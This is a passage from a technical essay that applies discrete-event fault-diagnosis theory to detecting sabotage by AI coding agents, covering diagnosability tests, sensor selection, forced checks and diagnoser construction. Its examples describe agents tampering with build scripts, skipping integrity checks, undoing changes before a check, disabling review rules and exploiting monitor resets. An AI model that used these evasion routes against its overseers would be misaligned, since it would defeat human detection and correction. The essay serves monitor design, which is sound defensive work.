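The tests for diagnosability and opacity rely on the automaton having finitely many states. A program with unlimited memory may never return to an earlier state, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it is diagnosable. This limits what an auditor can determine in general, but a particular program may still be easy to monitor, and someone may be able to prove it.

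The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. For any program *Q*, we can build an agent that first makes an unlogged choice between *f* and a harmless event *h*. In both cases it then runs *Q* and logs *tick* at every step. If *Q* stops, the agent from then on logs *bad* forever if it chose *f*, and *ok* forever if it chose *h*.

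If *Q* stops after *N* steps, the two logs match for *N* ticks and differ at the next entry, so the agent is diagnosable with a bound of *N* + 1. If *Q* never stops, both logs contain only ticks forever, and the agent is not diagnosable. An algorithm that decided diagnosability for every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

The same construction shows that no general method can calculate a ceiling on the detection bound for programs, like the ceiling of *Q*² events for an automaton with *Q* states. If an auditor could calculate such a ceiling from a program's text, they could run the program for that many steps to learn whether it ever stops, which no general method can determine.

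Recursive systems fall between finite automata and general programs. An AI agent might delegate a subtask to a copy of itself, which delegates part of it to another copy, and each copy returns its result to its caller. A pushdown system models this with a finite automaton and a stack, a list from which it can remove only the most recently added item. The stack records which callers are waiting. Algorithms can decide many questions about a single pushdown system, including whether it can reach a given state.

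Comparing two runs is harder, because each copy in the twin product needs its own stack, and two stacks can simulate the memory of any program. The halting proof can be adapted to use this. Suppose the log consists of successive snapshots of a computation, with every other snapshot written backwards because a stack returns items in reverse order. After *f*, the agent uses its stack to check that snapshot 1 follows correctly from snapshot 0, snapshot 3 from snapshot 2, and so on. After *h*, it checks the steps in between, from 1 to 2, from 3 to 4, and so on. Every step must therefore be correct in any log that both branches can produce. The two logs can match forever if the computation never stops, but must diverge if it does.

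Kobayashi and Hiraishi (2013) prove that opacity is also undecidable for pushdown systems in general, and identify a class for which an algorithm exists. Restricting unobserved behavior can make diagnosis decidable too. If the log records every delegation and every return, the two copies in the twin product always delegate and return together, so one stack holding pairs of callers is enough. In *Diagnosis in Infinite-State Probabilistic Systems*, Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux (2016) give procedures for a probabilistic version of such systems that need at most exponential memory, and show that slight extensions make the problems undecidable.

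Even a recursive system that is diagnosable may be hard to monitor in practice. A diagnoser has to track every state that fits the log, and there may be infinitely many such states when stacks can grow without limit. *Diagnosis and Opacity Problems for Infinite State Systems* points out that, for this reason, this way of building monitors does not always work for recursive systems.

If the agent's software limits delegation to ten levels and there are three kinds of subtask, there are 88,573 possible stacks, so the system is a finite automaton and the twin-product test gives an exact answer. If the software sets no limit, the modeller can still build a finite model by recording only the ten most recent callers and allowing any return beyond the tenth to lead to any caller. Like merging states, this only adds runs that the real system may not have. A finding that sabotage is detectable therefore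 holds for the real system, but a finding that it is undetectable may not.

By contrast, searching the real system's own runs can disprove a claimed detection bound but may run forever without confirming a true one. If a bound of 100 events is false, some harmful run and some harmless run still have the same log 100 events after the act, and a search through longer and longer runs will eventually find them. Kobayashi and Hiraishi likewise use finite approximations to derive a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a pushdown system to be diagnosable. A system that meets only the necessary condition remains undecided.

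Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking every agent running on one is a finite automaton. But one gigabyte of memory can hold 2 to the power of 8 billion different contents, far too many to search. A limit of ten levels in the agent's software therefore helps an auditor much more than the machine's memory limit does.

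## Adding records, checks and tests until the act is detectable

When a system fails the twin-product test, the test returns a harmful run and a harmless run whose logs can match forever. This pair helps identify a repair. If the runs differ in an event that the log omits, recording that event will separate them. If they match only because the agent keeps postponing an event that would reveal the act, someone can force that event to happen. If nobody needs the harmless run, forbidding it removes the match. The modeller has to run the test again after each change, because other pairs may remain.

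### Choosing what to record

Suppose a team's software lets an agent merge its code only after a reviewer has approved it. An honest agent waits for the approval and then merges. The harmful act *f* is to switch off this rule without leaving a log entry, so that the agent can merge first and get the approval later. If the log records only merges or only approvals, both runs leave the same single entry. If it records merges and approvals, the harmful run's log begins with *merge*, which no honest log does, so the monitor detects *f* within one event.

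This is a concrete version of an example that Cassez and Tripakis use in *Fault Diagnosis with Static and Dynamic Observers* to introduce the sensor-selection problem. The modeller has an automaton and a list of the kinds of event the system could record, and wants to record the fewest kinds that make the automaton diagnosable. If it isn't diagnosable even when the log records everything on the list, no selection will work.

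Otherwise, the modeller can start with the existing log and add records until the test passes. Each failed test returns a pair of runs with the same log. At the first place where their full sequences of recordable events differ, one run has an event *x* and the other has an event *y* or has ended. Recording both *x* and *y* makes the logs differ there, so adding one or two kinds of event always separates the pair. The merge example needs two, and adding the first seems to make no difference.

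Adding records never makes detection worse, so the modeller never has to remove one. If the list has 30 kinds of event, the process ends after at most 30 additions. If a returned pair matches on every recordable event, the modeller needs a different remedy.

Later additions may make some of the earlier records redundant. The modeller removes these by dropping one kind of record at a time and leaving it out if the system still passes. Every record left is then needed for the system to pass. Jiang, Kumar and Garcia (2003) call a similar set optimal in *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation*, but the modeller's set may still be much larger than the smallest one that passes. For example, an agent might have four ways of smuggling out data, each combining a network connection with a different second event (a file write, a shell command, a package installation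 or a change of permissions). Honest agents on this job do none of these things, so recording network connections alone is enough to detect all four methods. But if the modeller starts with all five records and drops network connections first, the other four all become necessary.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Yoo and Lafortune (2002), in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems*, proved that deciding whether there is a set of a given size that is enough is NP-complete. This means a proposed set is easy to check, here with the twin-product test, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds a set that is enough.

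Cassez and Tripakis give a shorter proof, which generalises the smuggling example. Suppose each method of attack uses exactly two kinds of event, and honest agents use neither. The log misses an attack if it omits both kinds. These pairs can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each kind of event and a line joining two points if no attack uses that pair. A log then detects every attack only if the kinds it omits are all joined to one another, forming a clique, so the smallest sufficient log omits the largest clique. Since any graph can arise in this way, a fast method for finding the smallest sufficient log would also find the largest clique in any graph, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

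With 30 kinds of event, there are about a billion possible selections. Testing them all at a millisecond each would take 12 days, whereas dropping one kind at a time takes 30 tests. Approximation may not help much. For the related problem of choosing sensors for a controller, *Approximating the minimal sensor selection for supervisory control* (2006) concludes that fast algorithms with good approximations most likely do not exist.

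The smallest set also depends on the deadline. In another example from Cassez and Tripakis, three events follow the harmful act, two *a*s and a *b*, and the second *a* comes last. A harmless run contains only one event, either an *a* or a *b*. If the log records both, the monitor can detect the act after two events. If the log records only *a*, the monitor can't detect the act until the third event, the second *a*. Recording only *a* is therefore not enough if the deadline is two events.

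A log can also save space by recording less about each event. If a harmful run contains *a* and then *b*, and a harmless run contains only one of them, the log only needs to show that something happened, because only the harmful run produces two entries. However, finding the smallest number of different labels a log needs for its entries is NP-complete too. Cassez and Tripakis prove this using graph colouring, in which joined points must have different colours. The colours correspond to labels, and joined points to events that the monitor has to tell apart.

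### Forcing a check

The log already provides for an entry that would reveal the backdoor, but a coding agent that can skip its integrity check can postpone that entry forever. Suppose the team's software now allows at most *m* skips in a row, then blocks the next round until the check has run.

The longest delay occurs when the agent commits *f* just after the first *edit* following a check, with all its skips still available. The events after *f* are then:

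- *test* and *report*, which make 2 events
- *skip*, *edit*, *test* and *report*, repeated *m* times, which make 4*m* events
- *bad*, which makes 1 event.

An honest agent can produce the same log until the last event, where its check records *ok*. The smallest bound is therefore 2 + 4*m* + 1 = 3 + 4*m* events, or 19 when *m* = 4. If the agent has already used *j* of its skips when it commits *f*, the delay is at most 3 + 4(*m* − *j*).

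| Skips allowed in a row | Least bound | Fewest checks in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100 |
| 1 | 7 | 50 |
| 4 | 19 | 20 |
| 9 | 39 | 10 |

Running fewer checks lengthens the delay before detection. If a round takes at most 8 hours and the monitor has 48 hours to detect sabotage, *m*, the limit on consecutive skipped checks, can be at most 5, because the act and the failed check then fall within six consecutive rounds. Checks that run at random, with no limit on the gaps between them, can't guarantee detection within 48 hours and give only a probability of it. The agent must also have no control over the limit. If it can reset the count of skips, the automaton needs an arrow for one more skip at every stage, and the endless cycle returns.

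A forced check still misses an effect that the agent undoes before the check runs, for example with the unlogged restoring event *r*. Allowing fewer skips doesn't help, because the agent can still undo the effect between *f* and the next check.

Recording the change solves this problem. Suppose a program outside the agent's control writes *changed* to the log immediately after any change to the build script. A tampered round then produces *edit*, *changed*, *test*, *report*, *changed*, *ok*, where the second *changed* records the restoration. If honest agents never change the script, the first *changed* proves tampering, and the bound is 1. Recording only the restoration, *r*, would also work in this automaton, with a bound of 3, but a real agent may have several ways of restoring a file.

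If honest agents sometimes change the script too, a *changed* entry doesn't prove sabotage by itself. The entry then also needs a fingerprint of the new version, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. The monitor can compare it with the fingerprints of approved versions. The same comparison would have exposed the file of zeros in Lynch and colleagues' scenario as soon as the training job loaded it.

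Recording changes to one script takes almost no storage, but a team that doesn't know which files matter needs far more, because it has to record changes to many files. If 1,000 agents each write to files 50,000 times a day, and each log entry takes 500 bytes, the log grows by 25 gigabytes a day.

### Switching records on only when needed

A record that takes a lot of resources to keep may be useful only at certain moments. In the coding agent's automaton, *f* can happen only between *edit* and *test*, so the program that watches the build script can start at each *edit* and stop at the next *test*. It then runs in only one of the four states of an honest round, and the bound is still 1.

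The merge example allows a similar saving. The monitor can record only merges at first, then switch to recording only approvals after the first merge. An approval that follows a merge proves that the agent switched off the rule. Cassez and Tripakis (2010), in *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers*, point out that switching sensors this way takes half as much energy as keeping both on.

The saving delays detection, since the monitor now needs two events after *f* instead of one. It also makes the guarantee more sensitive to mistakes in the automaton. If a real agent can merge without ever getting the approval, the switching monitor records a single *merge*, as it would for an honest agent. A monitor that kept both records would have detected the sabotage.

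The modeller can test a given switching policy in polynomial time. They combine each state of the agent with each state of the policy, treat any event that occurs while its record is off as unlogged, and run the usual test on the result. The guarantee also holds against an agent that knows the policy, because the test covers everything the automaton can do while a record is off.

Cassez and Tripakis treat the design of a policy for a fixed bound *K* as a game between the monitor and an opponent. The monitor chooses which events to record until the next log entry. The opponent then chooses events for two copies of the automaton, one harmful and one honest, and tries to take the harmful copy *K* steps past the act while both copies still produce the same log. A policy works exactly when it always prevents this. Solving the game gives every policy that works, and a further calculation finds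 the one with the lowest worst-case average number of active records.

The game's size grows in proportion to

*Q*² × 2^*e* × *K*,

where *Q* is the number of states and *e* is the number of kinds of event. For the eight-state coding agent, with five kinds of log entry and a bound of 3, the formula gives 6,144 positions. With 20 kinds of entry it gives about 200 million. Finding every policy can take time exponential in the number of positions, so a modeller may do better to propose a simple policy and test it. Yin and Lafortune later extended the construction to a wider class of properties, including opacity.

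Switching also takes time. *Minimization of Sensor Activation in Discrete-Event Systems with Control Delays and Observation Delays* (Hou, Weng and Li, 2023) gives an example in which the monitor should record *b* first and then *a*. The record of *b* can take one time unit to reach the monitor, and the monitor's command to start recording *a* can take another two. By then *a* may already have happened, and the monitor cannot tell the harmful run from a harmless one that contains only *b*. A recorder that takes a few seconds to start could miss a fast agent's actions in the same way. Hou and colleagues therefore require a policy to give the same result for any delays up to a known maximum.

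### Testing the agent to resolve a doubt

A monitor that can act as well as watch may be able to cause a revealing event instead of waiting for one. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) describes earlier work in which a controller forces chosen events to occur. Its own method starts after the monitor detects a fault, and controls the system so that the type of fault becomes clear quickly. Similarly, after an alarm about an AI agent, a company might run tests to find out whether the agent planted a backdoor or copied a password.

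The coding agent's monitor cannot determine after any *edit* whether sabotage has occurred, so testing whenever there is doubt would mean testing all the time. It is better to test just before an irreversible event. The software could therefore force an integrity check before every *deploy* and let the agent skip many checks between releases.

A test is useful only if its result depends on whether the act has happened. Asking the agent is a weak test because its answer, like its chain of thought, need not be true.

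In the password example, forcing the agent to open and close the file would reveal nothing, since copying changes none of the later events. The team could instead add a decoy password that works only on a server it monitors, so that any attempt to use it would leave an entry. This makes *use* an indicator event, as I-diagnosability requires, though the monitor still cannot detect a copy that nobody uses.

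A test can also check whether a system has become quiet. In *Active Diagnosis with Observable Quiescence*, Böhm, Haar and colleagues study controllers that can observe this. An ordinary log doesn't show whether an agent has stopped or is still working without leaving entries. A tool that confirms the agent is idle would add evidence that the log lacks.

### Restricting the agent

Records and checks give the monitor more evidence, while restricting the agent can make the existing evidence conclusive by preventing harmless runs that look like harmful ones.

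If the coding agent is allowed to change the build settings in every round, a failed integrity check no longer proves tampering, and the system is not diagnosable. Suppose the log records each change as *settings*, just after *edit*, and the clean build uses the new settings from the next round on.

If the team forbids changes to the settings, *bad* has only one explanation, and the bound is 3 again. A looser rule allows changes in at most *j* rounds in a row. Each such round can add five events to the delay, so the bound is 3 + 5*j*. With *j* = 1, the agent can change the settings in every other round, and the monitor needs at most 8 events to detect the act.

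*Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) developed the general theory. A controller reads the log and decides after each entry which events to allow. It can block only some events, such as a change of settings. Under the theory's assumptions, it can never block an unlogged event, so it cannot simply forbid *f*.

The paper's main example has a pump, a valve that can stick open or closed, and a sensor that shows only whether liquid is flowing. If the controller opens the valve, starts the pump, stops the pump and then closes the valve, a valve that has stuck open is undetectable, because the pump is already off when the controller tries to close the valve and there is no flow in either case. If the controller instead starts the pump, opens the valve, closes the valve and then stops the pump, the pump is still running when the valve should close,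 so continued flow reveals the fault.

Both sequences do the required work, but choosing the second makes the system diagnosable without another sensor. The controller that Sampath and colleagues computed also allows the first sequence, provided that the pump starts before the valve opens the next time. If the valve is stuck open, liquid will flow when the pump starts, before the controller has opened the valve.

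Blocking events can also make detection worse. If a controller pauses the coding agent after *report*, tampered and honest runs both end with *edit*, *test*, *report*, and the integrity check that would have distinguished them never happens. Sampath and colleagues show that a diagnosable system stays diagnosable if blocking events creates no new place where a run can end.

A restriction's main drawback is the useful work it prevents. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies guardrails that inspect an AI agent's proposed actions and block some of them. When blocking changes what the agent proposes next, records of unrestricted runs may not show the trade-off between safety and lost work, so a team would have to run the restricted agent to measure it. The diagnosability verdict does not depend on that measurement, provided the automaton already includes everything the agent could try after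 a refusal.

### Computing a controller

Sampath and colleagues' procedure first limits how many times a run can go round each cycle that keeps the monitor uncertain. It then removes any behaviour that would require the controller to block an event it cannot block, and any run that would end with the monitor still uncertain. Each removal can create more of either, so the procedure repeats these removals until nothing is left to remove. Raising the limit permits more behaviour but eventually lengthens the delay, as allowing the coding agent more skips does.

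*Optimal Constructions for Active Diagnosis* (Haar, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) treats the same problem as a game. After each log entry, the controller chooses which events to allow, and an opponent chooses what happens next. The controller wins if no log can stay ambiguous forever. It must always leave the system at least one possible event, since otherwise it could win by stopping everything.

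Deciding whether the controller can win is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in every case. The controller that Haar and colleagues construct needs memory exponential in the number of states, whereas the 1998 method needs doubly exponential memory. They also prove that exponential memory is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, the controller eventually has to block one of two events, and the right choice depends on a log entry from *n* steps earlier. It cannot block both without stopping the system, so it must store the last *n* entries. With two possible entries at each step and *n* = 20, the controller needs over a million states.

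Winning the game guarantees only eventual detection. A controller could allow the coding agent one skip before the next check, then two, then three, and so on. A check would eventually catch every lasting backdoor, but the delay would have no bound. Haar and colleagues show that if any controller can win, some controller can win with a bounded delay.

The controller with the shortest delay can need much more memory. In one family of examples, it needs at least *n*! states, which is about 3.6 million for *n* = 10. If a team accepts up to twice the shortest delay, the number of states needed grows exponentially again, which is slower. A team can also name an acceptable delay *d*, and the method then gives a controller that is at least as permissive as any controller with that delay and has a delay of at most 2*d* + 1.

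A team might prefer the controller that permits the most behaviour, but there may be no largest diagnosable set of runs. Suppose one set contains only runs in which *f* has happened, and another contains only harmless runs with the same logs. Each set is diagnosable by itself because *f* has happened in all of its runs or in none, but the combined set is not, because the logs can't distinguish the two kinds of run. *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems* (Hu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a condition called normality. If a permitted set contains a run, it must also contain every other run of the system with the same log. This rules out both sets in the example. The paper proves that a largest diagnosable set exists under this condition, and gives an algorithm that finds the largest one a controller can enforce.

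Hu and colleagues also cover systems made of many components, for which they say nobody had previously studied active diagnosis. The composed automaton for such a system can be exponentially large, and computing a controller for it can take time exponential in that size. They instead give each component its own controller and state conditions under which the controllers together make the whole system diagnosable. A modeller can work from the component models without building the composed automaton. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so suitable controllers may still exist for a design that fails them.

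## Building and running the monitor

The team can stop making repairs once the twin-product test finds a bound they accept. The test shows that some monitor can meet this bound, but it doesn't build one. The diagnoser that Sampath and colleagues introduced in 1995 meets the bound, and a short program can run it.

### Tracking the possible states

A diagnoser keeps a set of all the states the agent could be in, given the log so far. Each state in the set has a label. N means that the agent could have got there without committing the harmful act, and F means that it could have got there after committing it. The program has four steps:

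1. Put the agent's starting state in the set, with the label N.
2. Follow every unlogged event from every state in the set, and add the states it leads to. An arrow labelled *f* changes the label to F. Other arrows leave the label as it was, so F never changes back to N. Repeat until no new combination of state and label turns up.
3. Report *normal* if every label is N, *certain* if every label is F, and *uncertain* if the set contains both.
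4. When the next log entry arrives, follow every arrow with that name from every state in the set. The states at the ends of these arrows, with their labels, replace the old set. Go back to step 2.

Step 2 always ends, even if the agent has silent loops, because eight states and two labels allow only 16 combinations. For the original coding agent, the program produces these sets:

| Log entry | Set after the entry | Report |
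|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0N | normal |
| *edit* | 1N, 1'F | uncertain |
| *test* | 2N, 2'F | uncertain |
| *report* | 3N, 3'F | uncertain |
| then *ok* | 0N | normal |
| or *bad* | 0'F | certain |

After *bad*, every later set contains only states labelled F, so the alarm stays on.

In this automaton, the primes already show whether the agent has tampered with the script, so the labels are redundant. Labels are needed when harmful and harmless runs can reach the same state. *Overview of fault diagnosis methods for Discrete Event Systems* (Zaytoon and Lafortune, 2013) also illustrates this case. Suppose the unlogged restoring event *r* leads from 3' directly back to 3, so that the state no longer shows the tampering. The set is then {3N, 3F, 3'F} after *report* and {0N, 0F} after *ok*. The label F records that the agent may have tampered with the script and then restored it.

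The team can also learn when the act happened if the program replaces F with a count of the events since *f*. The count stops at the detection bound so that the number of labels stays finite. For the coding agent, the harmful state is then 1'F0 after *edit*, 2'F1 after *test*, 3'F2 after *report* and 0'F3 after the first *bad*. When the alarm is raised, the team therefore knows that the agent tampered with the script exactly three events ago, just after its last edit.

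*Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) describes the exact-delay alarm, which must sound a fixed number of steps after the fault. This requirement is stricter than a bound on the delay. The coding agent's monitor can meet it because the first *bad* always comes three events after *f*.

### Uncertainty that lasts and uncertainty that renews itself

Since a finite automaton has finitely many labelled sets, a diagnoser that stays uncertain forever must eventually repeat a cycle of uncertain sets. Sampath and colleagues showed that such a cycle rules out a detection bound only if it is F-indeterminate, meaning that two runs can follow it forever with the same log although only one of them contains *f*. If every run can continue and there are no silent loops, the system is diagnosable exactly when its diagnoser has no F-indeterminate cycle.

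The coding agent that can skip its integrity check has such a cycle. After *report*, the set is {3N, 3'F}. The entry *skip* then leads to {0N, 0'F}, and *edit*, *test* and *report* lead through {1N, 1'F} and {2N, 2'F} back to {3N, 3'F}. A tampered agent can repeat this cycle indefinitely through the primed states, and an honest agent can do the same through the unprimed ones.

If the check is compulsory again, but the agent can tamper with the script between rounds, just before the *edit* instead of just after it, the arrow *f* leads from 0 to 0'. The diagnoser starts with {0N, 0'F}, and in an honest run it goes through {1N, 1'F}, {2N, 2'F} and {3N, 3'F}. After *ok*, only 0N remains, but step 2 adds 0'F again because the agent could already have tampered with the script for the next round. The diagnoser therefore cycles through the same four sets as before, in the same order, and never reports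 *normal*, even though this system is diagnosable with a bound of 4.

| | Agent that can skip the check | Agent that can tamper between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Entry that closes the cycle | *skip* | *ok* |
| Where 3N leads | 0N | 0N, then 0'F through a new *f* |
| Where 3'F leads | 0'F | nowhere |
| Age of an undetected act | unlimited | at most 3 events |
| Diagnosable | no | yes, with bound 4 |

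The sets alone do not show the difference, so someone has to trace the arrows inside them and check whether a harmful run can complete the loop. For the agent that can tamper between rounds, each *ok* rules out any earlier act, so any later uncertainty concerns a new one. If the program counts events since *f*, the count returns to 0 after each *ok*. For the agent that can skip its check, however, the oldest possible act gets older with every skip. A team whose monitor always reports *uncertain* should therefore check the age of the suspected act before concluding that the monitor is useless.

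The twin-product search decides diagnosability much faster than a search for these cycles, so the diagnoser is mainly useful for monitoring the agent while it works. It can be used this way even when the system isn't diagnosable. Zaytoon and Lafortune give a six-state example in which the log can alternate between *a* and *b* forever with or without the fault. But two *a*s in a row can occur only after the fault, so the diagnoser detects the fault whenever they appear.

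*Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* calls this "trace diagnosability", which applies to single runs. In one of its examples, a power supply with two batteries, a leak usually goes undetected. The monitor can detect the leak in a run where the system switches mode while the battery is charged and the battery then runs down. It must keep a record that the battery was charged earlier.

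### Why no monitor without false alarms is faster

On every run, the diagnoser raises its alarm no later than any other monitor that uses the same automaton and log and never raises a false alarm.

The first part shows that the set is always accurate, meaning that after any log it contains a state labelled N exactly when some harmless run with that log ends there, and a state labelled F exactly when some harmful run does. The set is accurate at the start because step 2 follows every unlogged run from the starting state. Suppose it is accurate before a new entry. Any run that fits the longer log consists of a run that fitted the old one, followed by the new entry and possibly some unlogged events. Steps 4 and 2 follow exactly these continuations and label each correctly, so the set stays accurate. Bollig proves the corresponding result for monitors of more general properties in the same way.

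For the second part, suppose the diagnoser is not certain after some log. The set then contains a state labelled N, so some harmless run *v* has the same log. A monitor that raised the alarm on this log would also raise a false alarm on *v*. A monitor that avoids false alarms can therefore raise the alarm only when the diagnoser is already certain. The diagnoser itself raises no false alarms, because when every label is F, no harmless run has that log.

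So if any monitor can meet a bound of *K* events without false alarms, the diagnoser can too. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* calls a monitor maximal if it raises the alarm as soon as possible and keeps it on for as long as possible. Engineers can use this property to check a handwritten monitor. They run a model checker on the monitor and the system together to confirm that the monitor never raises a false alarm and always raises the alarm when the log makes the fault certain. If the system is diagnosable with the required bound, such a monitor also meets the deadline, so they do not need to check that separately.

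The first part of the proof shows that the next set depends only on the current set and the new entry, so the diagnoser does not have to reread old entries. For the coding agent, the set fits in 16 bits, one for each combination of state and label, however long the log is.

The result treats every harmless run in the automaton as possible. But if the automaton includes a long-term requirement, such as an audit that must eventually happen, some states may be dead ends from which the agent can no longer meet that requirement. A harmless dead end could keep the diagnoser uncertain even though no complete run passes through it. Bollig removes such states before building the monitor.

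### What a language model can add

Suppose a company gives an AI model the coding agent's log as a list of event names and asks it to watch for sabotage. After *edit*, *test*, *report*, the diagnoser is uncertain. If the AI model raises the alarm then, it will also accuse an honest agent that leaves the same three entries. The model may have good reasons to be suspicious, and a team may accept some false alarms in return for earlier warnings, but the team needs probabilities to decide how much suspicion should trigger an alarm.

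The monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic have much more to read than event names. The entry *test* might stand for several pages of output from the test program. An AI model reading those pages might notice that the build loaded a file it had never loaded before. To represent this in the automaton, the modeller splits *test* into two entries, *test* and *odd test*. What the change achieves depends on which agents can produce each entry:

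- If tampered builds always produce *odd test* and honest builds never do, the set after *odd test* is {2'F}, and the bound falls from 3 to 1.
- If honest builds never produce it but tampered builds only sometimes do, the monitor often detects the act after one event, but the bound is still 3.
- If both kinds of build sometimes produce either entry, the set after *odd test* is {2N, 2'F}, the same as after an ordinary *test*.

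The third case also covers an AI model that sometimes flags honest output and sometimes passes tampered output. The diagnoser cannot treat its verdict as proof, however often the model is right. But a flag could trigger an extra integrity check straight away, and the diagnoser could treat the result of that check as proof.

An AI model can read text that an automaton reduces to a few event names, and it may detect an attack that no modeller listed. The diagnoser tracks exactly what the log entries imply over a long session, which an AI model may fail to do. The company could therefore have the AI model translate each piece of output into an event name and let the diagnoser update its set. The guarantee would then depend on the translation, since a wrong name has the same effect as a wrong log entry.

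### Compiling the diagnoser or updating it live

A team can run a diagnoser by computing every possible set in advance and storing the sets as a new automaton, whose arrows show how each log entry changes the set. Alternatively, the program can store only the agent's automaton and compute each new set when an entry arrives. Zaytoon and Lafortune describe this as a choice between speed and memory. A precomputed diagnoser follows one arrow per entry, while one that computes sets as entries arrive does more work per entry but needs far less storage.

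The compiled version of the coding agent's diagnoser is small. Its 16 combinations of state and label could form 65,536 different sets, but only eight occur, four in an honest round and four after *bad*. In the worst case, however, the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states.

An invented example shows how this can happen. An agent edits either the server code or the client code, and the log records which. Just after a *server* edit, it can secretly plant a time bomb that crashes the program after exactly 19 more edits. Just after a *client* edit, it can make an honest mistake with the same effect. When *crash* appears in the log, the monitor can tell sabotage from a mistake only by checking whether the 20th edit before the crash was to the server or the client. Any of the last 20 edits could become the 20th before a crash, so the monitor has to store the type of each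 one. An automaton with 45 states can represent this agent, but its compiled diagnoser needs more than a million sets, because there are 2²⁰ possible sequences of 20 edits. A live diagnoser holds one set at a time and can store it in 90 bits.

For a larger automaton with 10,000 states, a set takes at most 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. If each state has ten arrows, an update follows at most about 200,000 of them. At a billion arrows a second, that takes 0.2 milliseconds, which is negligible when each of the agent's tool calls takes seconds. The program can also save each set it computes and look it up when the same situation recurs, which makes it as fast as a compiled diagnoser on the agent's usual routines.

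If the agent's automaton has many components, even storing two bits for every state, one for each label, may be impractical. With 20 components of five states each, this would take about 24 terabytes. But the agent can usually be in only a small fraction of these states at any moment, so the program can list just those. A list of 1,000 possible states takes about 8 kilobytes. The list may still grow if the log records little about many of the components, so the team should test its size on recorded logs before relying on it.

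Zaytoon and Lafortune recommend building a separate diagnoser for each kind of harmful act, just as the twin-product test runs once for each kind. A single diagnoser for ten kinds would need a label for every combination of acts that might have happened, or 1,024 labels for each state. Ten diagnosers with two labels each need only 20 labels in total for each state.

The diagnoser also has to start at the same time as the agent. If someone attaches it to a coding agent that has already run its tests, the first entry it receives may be *report*, which is impossible from the starting state 0. To join a session late safely, the diagnoser has to begin with every state the agent could have reached, under every label that fits, which for the coding agent means all eight states. After the next *edit*, the set shrinks to {1N, 1'F}, and the following integrity check shows whether the script has been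 tampered with. A monitor that restarts after a crash can avoid this delay if it saved its last set of states and its place in the log.

### When the log contradicts the model

If an entry arrives that no state in the set allows, step 4 leaves the set empty, and it stays empty. The program must check for this before it checks the labels, because "every label is F" is true of a set with no labels. Python's `all()` function, for instance, returns `True` for an empty list. A program that skipped this check would report that sabotage is certain or, if it tested for all N first, that everything is normal.

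Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, describe monitors with a separate verdict, "out-of-model", for observations that fit no run of the model. The other verdicts are that the property holds, that it fails, and that the answer is still unknown. An out-of-model verdict shows that the model needs correcting, but does not imply that the property has failed. In one of the paper's examples, an event arrives sooner than the model allows, but late enough that the property may still hold.

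Once such a monitor gives a definite verdict, that verdict can change only to out-of-model. Suppose the coding agent's log contains *bad*, so the diagnoser is certain of sabotage, and the next round ends in *ok*. The set before that entry is {3'F}, which has no arrow labelled *ok*, so the set becomes empty. The response team may have cleaned the build script after the alarm, and the modeller forgot to include a repair. Or a compiler update may have caused the first failure, and the agent was honest. The proof of sabotage relied on the automaton, so the earlier alarm should be reviewed once the log contradicts the automaton.

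Cimatti and colleagues also prove that narrowing the model by deleting runs can turn an *unknown* verdict into a definite one, or a definite verdict into *out-of-model*, but never the reverse. Deleting harmless runs can therefore make the monitor raise alarms earlier, but some of those alarms may be false if the real agent can produce the deleted runs.

An empty set proves that the automaton or the log is wrong, but many such errors don't empty the set. For example, an agent that also alters the reviewed source leaves the same log as an honest round, so the diagnoser reports *normal*. Zaytoon and Lafortune regard an exact diagnoser as an ideal because it requires a complete and correct model of the faults, which they consider unrealistic for complex systems.

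One response is to model only normal behaviour and treat anything else as a fault. For the coding agent, that means keeping only states 0 to 3 and raising the alarm when the set of possible states becomes empty. This monitor detects the backdoor at the same moment as the full diagnoser. The same is true for any automaton, because states labelled N can come only from other states labelled N, and the alarm depends only on when the last of them disappears. Including the states labelled F lets the monitor distinguish a log that fits the known harmful act from one that fits nothing in the model.

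A monitor that relies only on a model of normal behaviour treats any honest behaviour missing from that model as sabotage. Zaytoon and Lafortune report that a factory monitoring method that learns its normal model from observation can produce many false alerts and cannot guarantee that it will detect a given fault. An automaton learned from an agent's recorded runs would have the same weaknesses. But this approach can catch harmful acts that nobody thought to model, provided that they leave a log no honest agent could produce.

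A team running the full diagnoser can keep this advantage by treating an empty set as a separate kind of alarm. The program should save the last non-empty set and the entry that contradicted it, since together they show which arrow is missing. Until someone explains the entry, there is no guarantee about what the agent is doing, so the team should block irreversible actions such as *deploy*.

If the explanation is harmless, the modeller adds the missing behaviour and runs the twin-product test again, because the new runs may lengthen the bound or remove it. The program then replays the whole log through the corrected automaton to recover the right set. If the old entries are gone, the program has to start again with every state the agent could be in, as it does when it joins a session late. Starting again from {0N} would be a serious mistake, because it would clear the agent of everything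 it had done so far. An agent that knew of such a reset could tamper with the script and then trigger the reset by producing an entry that the model does not allow.

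## Logs that arrive late, lose entries or are altered

The diagnoser's guarantee assumes that every run leaves exactly one log and that the monitor receives each entry as soon as the event happens. In practice, entries pass through networks and software that can delay, drop or garble them, and an agent with enough access might change them. The modeller then has to account for every log that a run might leave.

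### Runs with several possible logs

Let Λ(*w*) be the set of logs that the monitor might have received by the end of run *w*. If recording and delivery are perfect, this set contains only *P*(*w*). Otherwise it can contain several logs, and two runs *u* and *v* are confusable if they have at least one in common:

Λ(*u*) ∩ Λ(*v*) ≠ ∅.

*Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems with Uncertain Observations*, by Su, Zanella and Grastien, bases its definition of diagnosability on this overlap. It keeps the 1995 definition except for the condition *D*, which now requires every run *w* for which Λ(*w*) overlaps Λ(*st*) to contain *f*.

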